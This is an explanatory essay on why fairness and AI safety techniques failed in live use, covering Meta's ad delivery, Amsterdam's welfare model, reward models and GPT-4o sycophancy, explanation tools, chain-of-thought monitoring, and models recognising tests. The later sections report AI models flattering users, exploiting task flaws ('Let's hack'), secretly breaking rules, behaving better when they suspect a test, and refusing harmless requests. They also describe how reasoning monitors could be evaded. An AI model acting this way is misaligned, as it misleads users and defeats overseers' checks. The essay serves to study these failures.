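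Vladimirova and colleagues want developers to publish a "Fairness Card" with any claim of fairness, listing the prompts, groups, settings and scoring method used and how refusals were handled. Auditors often drop refusals as missing data, so they can miss a safety filter that refuses some groups more often than others. Vladimirova and colleagues admit that a developer could still choose flattering prompts, and that a card does not directly address unfair decisions about jobs or credit. They reply to people who blame biased training data instead that nobody can tell whether better data has helped without a consistent way to measure fairness.

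This diagnosis fits some hidden failures much better than others. Gonen and Goldberg and Buolamwini and Gebru needed only a different test to find the failures they reported. A card that listed every group tested would at least let readers notice that an employer had never tested mothers as a group. But a college can describe its own test in full and still not know what nine other colleges will do. And when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, no model can close the gap in every metric, so better evaluation will keep finding one.

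## What happened when fairness techniques without guarantees went into live use?

Researchers found most of these hidden failures with proofs, models and existing data. Live use is harder to study because outsiders rarely get the records they need. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of five years of decisions at a public employment agency, notes that comparatively few independent evaluations cover systems that public bodies use.

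Two of the best-documented cases are Meta's delivery of housing ads and Amsterdam's screening of welfare applications. A legal settlement made Meta's fairness targets public, and Amsterdam gave journalists its code and ran the journalists' tests on its own data. Less open organisations may have done better or worse, so we can't tell from these cases how often such techniques fail.

### Meta's housing ads

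An advertiser on Facebook or Instagram chooses a target audience, and Meta's software decides who in that audience sees the ad. Researchers showed in 2019 that this second step can skew an ad towards one race or gender even when the advertiser's targeting is neutral. The US Justice Department accused Meta of discriminating in housing ads, and in a 2022 settlement Meta agreed to build the Variance Reduction System.

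"Variance" does not have its usual statistical meaning here. An impression is one showing of an ad to one user. Take everyone who fits the advertiser's target audience, count all the ads of any kind that they saw on Meta in the past 30 days, and let $E_g$ be the share of those impressions that went to group $g$. Let $D_g$ be the group's share of the impressions of the ad in question. Then

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g |E_g - D_g|$$

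Suppose Black users make up 42% of the first count and white users 58%, but Black users receive 62% of the ad's impressions. The race variance is half the sum of the two 20-point gaps, or 20%, and Meta would have to move a fifth of the impressions from Black to white users to eliminate it. The real calculation uses four racial categories, and Meta estimates each user's race from their surname and zip code.

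Under the settlement, 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions must have a gender variance of at most 10%. For race, 81% of these ads must have a variance of at most 10%, and 61% must have a variance of at most 5%.

Meta tries to meet these targets by changing bids. Whenever a user is about to see an ad, the ads aimed at that user compete in an auction, and each gets the score

$$\text{bid}\times\text{estimated action rate} + \text{quality}$$

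The estimated action rate is the estimated chance that the user will click on the ad or do whatever else the advertiser wants. The Variance Reduction System multiplies the bid by a number that raises or lowers it, and no theorem limits the other effects of this adjustment. A machine-learning module trained on past data chooses whether to raise or lower the bid, using the latest variance measurement and a summary of the user that doesn't state their race or gender. For example, an ad with a bid of 2, an action rate of 5% and a quality score of 0.02 has a total of 2 × 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.12. Raising the bid by half increases the total to 0.17, enough to beat a rival with 0.15, while halving the original bid reduces the total to 0.07.

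Every four months, Meta sends the consulting firm Guidehouse data on each housing ad's impressions by group, and Guidehouse recalculates the variance. Meta pays for this review. Guidehouse gets no information about costs and runs no test ads of its own.

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports the first independent test. The researchers bought ads in pairs and labelled only one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which turned the system on. Meta requires advertisers to label real housing ads, so none of the ads was actually about housing. The six designs advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. The researchers ran each design on three audiences to measure race and three to measure gender, for a total of 36 pairs. Each ad ran for a day on a $20 budget.

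The researchers built the audiences from North Carolina voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. Meta tells advertisers the region of the people who see an ad, but not their race. So the researchers took Black voters from some regions and white voters from others, and inferred each viewer's race from their region.

The system reduced race variance from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 race tests, and to below 5% in 15 of them. Gender variance needed less correction because it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 tests without the system.

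One step in this calculation favours Meta. Outsiders can't see $E_g$, so the researchers estimated it by averaging the delivery of all the ads that had the system on. Those ads will tend to be close to their own average even if that average is wrong. A second estimate largely removes this concern. When an advertiser uploads a list of people, Meta reports roughly how many it could match to accounts. The matched audiences were about 43% Black and 45% male, almost the same as the average delivery of 42% and 45%.

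The ads with the system on also reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and each person cost 12% more to reach. Both ads in a pair had the same budget, so the lower reach alone would raise the cost per person by about 11%. Reach probably fell because the system has to win auctions that the ad would otherwise have lost, and those impressions are more expensive.

A smaller reach can lead to leveling down, which means closing a gap between groups by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. For example, a correction might close the gap for an ad that reaches 600 Black and 400 white users by reducing its reach to 380 of each. Imana and colleagues looked for leveling down in the six pairs that used the hair-product ad, which they expected to skew towards Black women. In four pairs, both groups lost exposure. In a fifth, one group lost a lot without a corresponding gain for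 the other.

Six comparisons are weak evidence. If the reach of both groups rose or fell together by chance, it would fall in at least four of the six about a third of the time. The average over all 36 pairs is better evidence, but it shows only that total reach fell. The two ads in each pair also went to separate audiences so that they would not bid against each other, and other advertisers may have competed harder for one audience than the other. A campaign that spends thousands of dollars over several weeks might produce different results from a $20 ad.

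At least part of the extra cost of Meta's system comes from how Meta built it, rather than from fairness itself. Imana and colleagues tested this by splitting the $20 into four $5 campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and comparing the total with a single ad under Meta's system. In the vast majority of comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in each group for the same money. Most advertisers could not split their campaigns this way because they don't know their audience's race, but Meta could do it with the estimates it already makes.

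The settlement's targets also allow results that few people would call fair. They count impressions instead of people, so if men and women each account for half of $E_g$, an ad shown once to 100 men and 100 times to one woman has zero variance. The targets also weight large and small ads equally. Imana and colleagues illustrated this with about 33,000 political ads, for which Meta publishes spending and audience data. If Meta left out the largest 19% of such ads, it would still meet the 81% target, even though those ads account for 79% of all impressions. They had no evidence that Meta does this, only that Guidehouse's calculation would not reveal it.

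Meta also volunteered to use the system for employment and credit ads, where the settlement sets no targets. The researchers ran the hair-product ad three times with each label and three times without one. When it was labelled as a housing ad, its audience was 43–44% Black. When it was labelled as an employment or credit ad, its audience was 55–60% Black, not far from the 60–65% for the unlabelled version. The test covered only one ad design, but the results suggest that the legal targets mattered at least as much as the technique.

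*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) summarizes the audit and was written with feedback from two of the auditors. It adds that the system covers only race and gender, and only one at a time, which leaves room for fairness gerrymandering against groups such as Black women.

Court oversight of the settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026. Without the reports the settlement required, outsiders would have to buy test ads, as Imana and colleagues did, to check whether Meta still meets the targets.

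### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, hoping to investigate fewer welfare applicants and choose them more accurately. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants at home. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations found no evidence of wrongdoing.

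The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and chose a type of model that shows how each feature affects the score.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the following results for the first version. A wrong flag is one on an application that did not need investigating.

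| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged applicants, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of applicants who did not need investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |

The city chose to equalise the last row, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. This metric is easy to confuse with the false positive rate. Dividing the last row by the one above it shows that about 53% of the Dutch applicants in these data did not need investigating, compared with 40% of the non-Dutch ones. So even if the model had met the city's metric perfectly, with exactly 14% in the last row for both groups, it would have wrongly flagged 35% of the non-Dutch applicants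 who did not need investigating and 26% of the Dutch ones.

Before using the model live, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as others to be wrongly flagged, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also tested its own caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

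The data scientists then reweighted the training data, like the imaginary benefits office. They gave more weight to Western applicants who had needed investigating and to non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to everyone else. A standard formula for such weights, which may differ from the one Amsterdam used, is

$$w(g,y)=\frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)}$$

where $g$ is the group and $y$ is whether the case needed investigating. Suppose the data contain 600 Western cases, of which 270 needed investigating, and 400 non-Western cases, of which 260 did. If need were unrelated to nationality, the same 53% of each group would have needed it, or 318 and 212 people. The weights are therefore 318/270, or 1.18, for the Western cases that needed investigating and 212/260, or 0.82, for the non-Western ones. For cases that did not need it, they are 0.85 and 1.34.

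With these weights, nationality no longer helps predict the label in the training data, but that doesn't guarantee that a model trained with them will wrongly flag new Western and non-Western applicants equally often. Still, the weights seemed to work on the pre-pilot data. The share of wrong flags became almost equal for the two groups, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

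Reweighting had already widened the gap in the second row of the table, as one would expect when base rates differ. Full-time parents had been more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting increased this difference too. The city had not included parenthood in its bias analysis.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The bias by nationality had reversed, with Dutch nationals now more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigating.

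Part of this is fairly easy to explain. More than 50% of the cases in the training data needed investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. Suppose the model's scores were accurate for data in which half of all cases need investigating, and the true share among new applicants was 7%. If nothing else differed, the odds that an application scoring 0.56 needed investigating would be

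$$\frac{0.56}{0.44}\times\frac{0.07}{0.93}\approx 0.096$$

which is a probability of about 9%. The city would have been sending people to investigators on very weak grounds. The true share is unknown, since caseworkers may miss cases, but Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low. Raising it would have reduced the number of flags.

A guarantee would not necessarily have fixed the bias, and nobody has explained why the bias reversed. The 2023 applicants may have differed from earlier ones in ways the reweighting did not account for. The city had also tested the reweighted model on the same pre-pilot data that had revealed the problem, which is weaker evidence than success on new applications. The labels may also have contributed, because the city admitted that deciding what needed investigating was partly subjective. The pilot's errors fell on the same groups as the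 caseworkers' errors had, so the way staff judge applications may have affected both results.

*Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026), a simulation study, found that reweighting can shift errors onto smaller groups with higher base rates. That finding doesn't explain the shift in Amsterdam, where the errors moved onto Dutch nationals, who had the lower base rate in the earlier data.

Chance may also have played a part. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would be 12.2%. That gap of 2.2 points has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the true gap could easily be zero. But if the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men and 36.6% of the women, the gap would be 6.6 points with a margin of error under 5 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

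This may help explain why the accounts of the pilot disagree. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, states that the model appeared to work better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The official record of the system, *Researchworthiness* in the Algorithm Register, still includes the city's claim from before the pilot that the model treats nearly all groups more equally than caseworkers do. The record also lists the system as out of use.

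The sources also disagree about what the model was compared with. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two, while the Pulitzer Center reports that a person also reviewed each application. When the city later reran parts of its analysis for the journalists, it couldn't fully reproduce its earlier results.

Still, the pilot served its purpose. It lasted a few months, the city had decided beforehand to measure both bias and accuracy, and in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge, stopped the project. The city estimates that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. It had needlessly investigated some applicants in the meantime, but far fewer than if it had trusted the pre-pilot results and adopted the model permanently.

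Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months to improve the model. Stopping also meant returning to caseworkers whose own bias the city had measured and not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, described this as "a bit like no decision." In March 2022, a council of welfare recipients and their advocates had asked the city to abandon the project. Their objection, which a fairer model would not have answered, was that running an algorithm on every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

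### Corrections applied after the fact

Amsterdam could retrain its model because it had built it. An organisation that buys a system often sees only the scores and can do little except adjust them. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested six such adjustments on records from a public college in Ontario, Canada. The college uses software to predict which new students will not finish their programme, so that advisors can contact them early.

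This test used real student records but was not a live deployment, so it did not affect any student's support. The researchers could not experiment on the college's own system, so they trained a similar model and treated it as if a vendor had locked it. They then measured the results on 42,138 records kept out of training.

Before any adjustment, the model flagged about 24% of domestic students and 8% of international students as at risk. It missed 44% of the domestic students who went on to struggle and 56% of the international students who did.

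One adjustment set a separate threshold for each group to make flagging rates roughly equal, and it flagged about half of all students. McConvey and colleagues calculate that a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisors would have about 100 flagged students per advisor in the first weeks of term, so advisors could no longer use the flags to decide whom to see first. But the researchers had chosen the 50% target. A 20% target would have given a more manageable number, but would still have ignored real differences between the groups.

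Other adjustments had almost no effect. One method, which fits a separate model to each group's scores, changed 23 of the 42,138 predictions when correcting for age and none when correcting for gender or residency. A college using it could report that it had adopted a fairness technique while sending advisors nearly the same list as before.

Two fairness methods widened a gap between international and domestic students. Both treated the smallest group, international students, as the disadvantaged one, although the model already flagged them as at risk much less often than domestic students. One method changed 706 predictions, all for international students and all from "at risk" to "likely to succeed". The share of struggling international students whom the model missed rose from 56% to 77%.

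This failure is partly due to how the researchers implemented the methods, since a college could specify which group needs help. When they reran the tests with the more frequently flagged group set as the disadvantaged one, the method that had changed 706 predictions changed none, because its other checks also depended on the disadvantaged group being small. The other method narrowed the gap in flagging rates between domestic and international students from 16 percentage points to 9, but it also missed more struggling domestic students.

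The researchers call an adjustment "fairness theatre" when it improves the metrics but the errors that students experience stay the same or get worse. In their clearest example, a method had to make the rates at which the model recognised students who would succeed differ by no more than 5 points between gender groups. It did this by predicting success for almost everyone. The model then missed 84% of struggling women, up from 56%, and 73% of struggling men, up from 41%.

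Women and men were already only 3.5 points apart. The large gap was with a third group, the 42 students in the test data whose gender was unknown. Judging by the group's published rates, 18 of them succeeded, and the model had recognised 12 of those. So the method apparently changed 4,842 predictions because of the six it missed. A developer who looked only at the gap would see a large improvement.

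McConvey and colleagues can't tell whether the college's real system makes similar errors. They studied only one college, so their exact rates probably don't apply elsewhere. More generally, it seems that a buyer who sees only a score can satisfy a metric in ways that help nobody, because the metric doesn't specify which errors should change.

### Google's images of people

Google's image generator failed much more visibly. Image generators learn from existing pictures, and often show only one type of person for a request such as "a doctor". In February 2024, Google added an image generator to its chatbot Gemini that it had tuned to show a range of people. Users soon posted pictures in which Gemini had depicted some German soldiers from 1943 as Black or Asian. About three weeks after the launch, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

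The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, published an explanation titled *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better.* He wrote that someone who asks for football players probably wants to see a range of people, but someone who asks for a particular kind of person, or for people in a historical setting, should get what they asked for. The tuning had failed to account for cases that clearly should not show a range. He added that the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

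This is Google's account of its own mistake, and the company did not publish the tuning method or the tests it ran before the launch, so it is unclear whether those tests included historical requests. If they did not, trying a few requests in which variety would be wrong would have been enough to find the failure, without any new theory. Google turned the feature back on for paying users in August 2024, with a newer image model.

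The failure was discovered quickly because anyone could see it in a single picture. By contrast, people can't notice a housing ad they were never shown, and an advertiser who pays 12% more per person can't tell why, because Meta does not report how its system changes bids.

### LinkedIn's recruiter searches

LinkedIn's engineers reported a much better result. Recruiters search LinkedIn for candidates, and a model ranks the matches. In 2018 LinkedIn began re-ranking the matches by gender. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems with Application to LinkedIn Talent Search* (2019), by Sahin Cem Geyik, Stuart Ambler and Krishnaram Kenthapadi, describes how the re-ranking works.

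For each search, the software calculates the share of women among everyone who matches. If it is 40%, the top 5 results should include at least 2 women, the top 10 at least 4, and so on, with a similar minimum for men. The software fills the list from the top. If one group is about to fall below its minimum, the next place goes to that group's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise, it goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group that has not reached its maximum. With two groups, this method always meets the minimums as long as enough candidates of each gender remain.

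LinkedIn compared the new ranking with the old one in a randomised test on real recruiters. The number of searches with representative results nearly tripled, to over 95% of all searches. Business measures, such as how many messages recruiters sent and candidates accepted, did not change significantly. LinkedIn then gave the new ranking to all recruiters.

The gain in representation is unsurprising, because the software directly sets the quantity that the metric measures. It is weak evidence about hiring, because a recruiter can still skip the women on a balanced list. LinkedIn did not report whether recruiters hired more women. The 40% also depends on who matches the search, so if women are less likely to list a certain skill, the minimum for them will be lower in searches for that skill.

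Tom Sühr, Sophie Hilgard and Himabindu Lakkaraju tested this next step in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2021), using simulated hiring decisions with profiles from TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs. The same kind of re-ranking generally led people to choose more candidates from under-represented groups, though the effect depended heavily on the job and the candidates' profiles. This makes LinkedIn's claim more plausible, but it doesn't test LinkedIn's system. That would require data on recruiters' searches and what they did with the results, which LinkedIn holds. The favourable figures therefore come from the company alone, whereas outsiders tested Meta's system and examined Amsterdam's.

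The table sets these results side by side. The times run from the start of live use.

| | Metric met | Outcome | How people found the failure | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Race variance below 10% in all 18 race tests | 9.8% fewer people reached, at 12% higher cost per person | Outside researchers bought paired ads | About two and a half years |
| Amsterdam | Nearly equal share of wrong flags by nationality, before the pilot | Nationality bias reversed, and more investigations | The city's own pilot | A few months |
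| Ontario college records | Similar flagging rates, or similar recognition of successful students | Half of all students flagged, or most struggling students missed | Researchers counted errors by group | Not in live use |
| Google | None published | Historically wrong images and needless refusals | Users posted the images | About three weeks |
| LinkedIn | Representative results in over 95% of searches | Effect on hiring unknown | No failure reported, and no outside check | Not applicable |

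## Which failures of AI safety techniques did testing miss?

Amsterdam dropped a model that had done well in tests after trying it on real applicants for a few months. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had also done well in tests, about five days after releasing it. Testing also missed failures in tools that explain a model's decisions and in defenses against altered images. Other researchers found these failures by running checks that the inventors had not thought of or had not pushed far enough. Reading a model's written reasoning works fairly well as a safety check today, but nobody can prove that it will keep working.

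### Training on human preferences

A language model first learns to predict text, which does not by itself make its answers helpful or safe. Developers therefore show people pairs of answers and ask which one is better. They use these choices to train a reward model, a second program that gives each answer a score $r$. They usually fit it so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

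$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 points more than B, people should prefer A about 88% of the time. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a small model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same method.

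A reward model's score is a surrogate measure, since it predicts which answer people would pick, not which would serve them best. Even a very accurate reward model can fail when a program searches for high scores. Suppose it scores 999 of every 1,000 answers correctly but gives the remaining one, a piece of empty flattery, far too many points. If the program picks the highest-scoring of 10 answers, the chance that they include an overrated one is about 1%. If it picks from 5,000, the chance is over 99%. A test on randomly chosen answers would put the reward model's accuracy at 99.9% in both cases.

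Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller models to imitate it, and optimised answers against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. Their formulas for these curves fit the experiments well but may not hold for other systems. In the same year, Joar Skalse and colleagues proved that if a system could adopt any behaviour, raising a surrogate reward can lower the true one unless the two rank all behaviours identically or one of them gives every behaviour the same value.

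OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules, and whether users like them (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). For an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

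A small increase in the weight given to user feedback can make training push a model towards flattery. Suppose the main reward signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user feedback scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If user feedback counts for 30% of the total, the honest answer leads by 0.68 to 0.62. At 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.66 to 0.64.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though none explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI decided the users' response outweighed these doubts.

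OpenAI began releasing the new model on Thursday 24 April. The model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI saw that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

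The user trial was a weaker check than it seemed because it partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which the new training signal had taught the model to improve. A good result was therefore likely whether or not the answers were good for people. Similarly, every patient in the heart-drug trial already had fewer extra heartbeats before anyone compared deaths.

OpenAI could have found this failure without a new theory. It had discussed flattery as a risk for some time, and researchers at Anthropic had published tests for it in 2023. OpenAI had no such test in its release process but has since added one. With a theory of how reward signals combine, the company might have foreseen that its changes were risky together, but a flattery test would have been much easier to get.

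OpenAI also promised to let testers' judgement block a release even when the metrics are good. This seems sensible, but the testers being right once is weak evidence for it, because OpenAI did not report how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. The quick withdrawal also doesn't show that live use reliably exposes flattery. This update made the model noticeably worse within days, and one that made it only slightly more flattering might have stayed in place.

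### Tools that explain a model's decisions

An explanation tool can help people catch a model that gets the right answer for the wrong reason, such as a program that reads X-rays by relying on a hospital's watermark instead of the patient's lungs. One such tool, the saliency map, highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most. The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how much the model's score changes when each pixel changes slightly. Other methods modify the gradient to produce cleaner pictures, and many researchers judged them by whether the highlighted parts looked reasonable.

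In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights, the numbers it had learned, with random ones, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. This erased what the network had learned, so pictures explaining what it had learned should have changed completely. The pictures from the plain gradient and a method called GradCAM did change, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same.

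These pictures had looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects. A person who saw a bird's outline could easily conclude that the network had recognised the bird. Adebayo and colleagues found that an edge detector, which finds outlines without any trained model, gave strikingly similar results.

Some methods were harder to judge, such as Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the sum by the difference between the two images. After randomisation, the bird was still visible in the output, but the output no longer matched the earlier one on which pixels counted for or against the answer. The multiplication helps explain why the bird stayed visible. If the background is black and has the value zero, the product there is zero whatever the network has learned, so the shape of the object remains.

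In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The network did no better than guessing on new images, but Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the picture. If a doctor had used this method with a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the explanations might have looked sensible.

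An explanation can pass these checks and still be wrong, and a later theorem shows how wrong it can be. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that give each input, such as a borrower's income, a share of the credit for the model's output. Its theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output for some baseline. It is linear if, when the inputs affect the output separately, each gets the share it would have received alone. Two very popular methods, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, have both properties.

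For example, suppose a lender's model uses only income, and predicts a 20% chance of repayment for an applicant with no income and a 60% chance for one who earns $50,000. If the baseline is no income, completeness requires the method to give income a share of 40 percentage points. The prediction might rise steadily to $50,000 and beyond, or it might peak at 70% for $40,000 and then fall by one point for every extra $1,000. Income's share is the same in both cases, but earning $5,000 more would raise the prediction for the applicant who earns $50,000 in the first case and lower it in the second.

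Bilodeau and colleagues proved a limit on what users can learn from the share of a model's output attributed to each input. For any sufficiently flexible class of models, including ordinary neural networks, no rule that uses only these shares can be guaranteed to beat random guessing across the whole class at deciding whether the output rises or falls with an input, or whether the model ignores that input. An input with a share of zero can still affect the output, yet they cite a study that inferred from zero shares that certain clinical trial eligibility rules had no effect.

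The theorem concerns the worst case, so a method could still do well on the models people build. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on eight standard datasets and found that they can fail there too. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related result for very simple functions in which a single group of inputs is correlated, and shows that giving credit to whole groups of inputs can avoid the problem. It is often easier to change an input and run the model again, as the lender could do with an income of $55,000.

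Researchers have repeated with newer tools the mistake they made with saliency maps. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a language model's internal numbers as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a very large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one concept, such as flattery or legal language, which would let them see what the model is processing. In one common test, an AI system describes what triggers a feature, and researchers check whether the description predicts where the feature will be active.

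Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied these metrics to language models with random weights. In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores were similar to those for trained models. Even a random network keeps different words apart, so it can have features that respond to a single word, and such features are easy to describe. The trained models also had features that responded to a wider range of words, particularly in later layers, but the usual scores did not measure this difference.

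In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. Three designs found only 7–9% of the features, although each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth found 43%. They then compared normal autoencoders on a real language model with ones in which they kept some parts random or close to random.

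| Test | Normal autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the model's internal numbers | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting where features are active from descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding single features that match known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The partly random autoencoders could still learn. In one version, each dictionary entry could turn by up to about 37 degrees from its random starting direction, so the table does not show that normal autoencoders learn nothing meaningful. But a score of 0.90 does not prove that a developer has found a model's real concepts. There is no accepted theory yet for determining when these features are the ones the model uses.

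### Defenses for image classifiers

Small changes to a picture can make a classifier misread it, as when one labeled a cat as guacamole. Developers have proposed many defenses against such changes. Most of these defenses change how the classifier learns or how it processes the picture, and their inventors supported them with tests on altered images. When independent researchers tested a set of published defenses more thoroughly in 2018, most failed.

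The original tests partly measured how hard the testers tried. Suppose a tester has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw on each day of work. The flawed defense then has a 77% chance of looking sound after five days and about a 5% chance after 60. A defense's inventor has little reason to spend another 55 days trying to break it, and may miss the flaw in testing for the same reason they missed it in the design.

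Researchers can now prove that some defenses work instead of relying on testing. *Science of Safe AI* names interval bound propagation, which calculates the full range of outputs that a range of inputs could produce, and randomized smoothing, which takes a vote among the model's predictions on many noisy copies of an image. These guarantees cover only input changes below a set size, and the workshop's participants wanted research on robustness to threats that developers did not anticipate in training.

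### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A second program can monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) reported that misbehaving models often describe what they are about to do. Some wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their task. A monitor that reads this can catch misbehaviour that is hard to recognise from the model's actions alone.

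A partial theory explains why the technique works. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass each piece of text through a fixed number of layers. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes text and then reads it. A long enough series of steps, each depending on the last, therefore has to pass through the written text.

This argument shows that on hard tasks the text must contain information the model uses, but not that a person can understand it. A model could use ordinary words with private meanings, or write down harmless steps and do the incriminating ones internally. Korbak and colleagues expect the text to be readable by default because models learn from human writing, but no theorem guarantees this, and further training may change it. On easier tasks, which could include some dangerous actions, the model may not need to write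 anything down.

Ordinary development decisions could make a model's reasoning less readable. If developers reward only correct final answers, the reasoning may drift from clear English, as it did in some earlier language models. If they also penalise reasoning that looks bad, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good without changing its behaviour. Even using a monitor to find and fix flaws in training could favour models whose misbehaviour the monitor misses. Researchers are also working on designs that reason in internal numbers instead of words, which would leave a monitor little to read.

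A decline of this kind can look like better behavior. Suppose a model misbehaves 100 times and the monitor catches 90 of those cases. With the next model, the monitor raises only 45 alarms. The new model may have misbehaved 50 times, with the monitor still catching 90%, or it may have misbehaved 100 times and written down much less of what it was doing. Korbak and colleagues suggest measuring the catch rate directly, by giving models tasks in which the developer knows when they have misbehaved.

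OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of the company's previous model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, had already warned in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that commercial pressure could lead to models whose reasoning can't be monitored. It recommended that companies agree on how to measure monitorability and consider it when they decide what to release. These steps could help a company notice the problem before it loses a monitor it depends on, though they would not guarantee that reasoning stays monitorable.

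### Models that recognise tests

A test is useful only if the system behaves in it roughly as it will in use. Volkswagen deliberately programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and turn on full pollution controls only then. On the road, some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A language model could also come to recognise tests and behave differently in them, without anyone intending it, because its training data includes a great deal about AI tests and many test questions look artificial.

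In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models recognise tests, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use. Given one example from a test and one from real use, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would identify the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. That model is now well behind the leading ones. The International AI Safety Report 2026 concluded that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

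Recognising a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and some evidence suggests that it does. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported on a training method meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules. After the training, OpenAI's o3 model secretly broke rules in 0.4% of test cases, down from 13%. But it also mentioned more often that it might be in a test. The model broke the rules less often when the researchers altered its reasoning to strengthen this suspicion, and more often when they weakened it. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear outside tests, and nobody knows how much.

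When a model can recognise tests, the results can be much weaker evidence. Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, as the chatbot filter did, but recognises 80% of them and always behaves well in those. Only the other 600 tests are evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. If the model recognises every test, the tests put no bound on its failure rate in real use, and running more tests of the same kind would not help.

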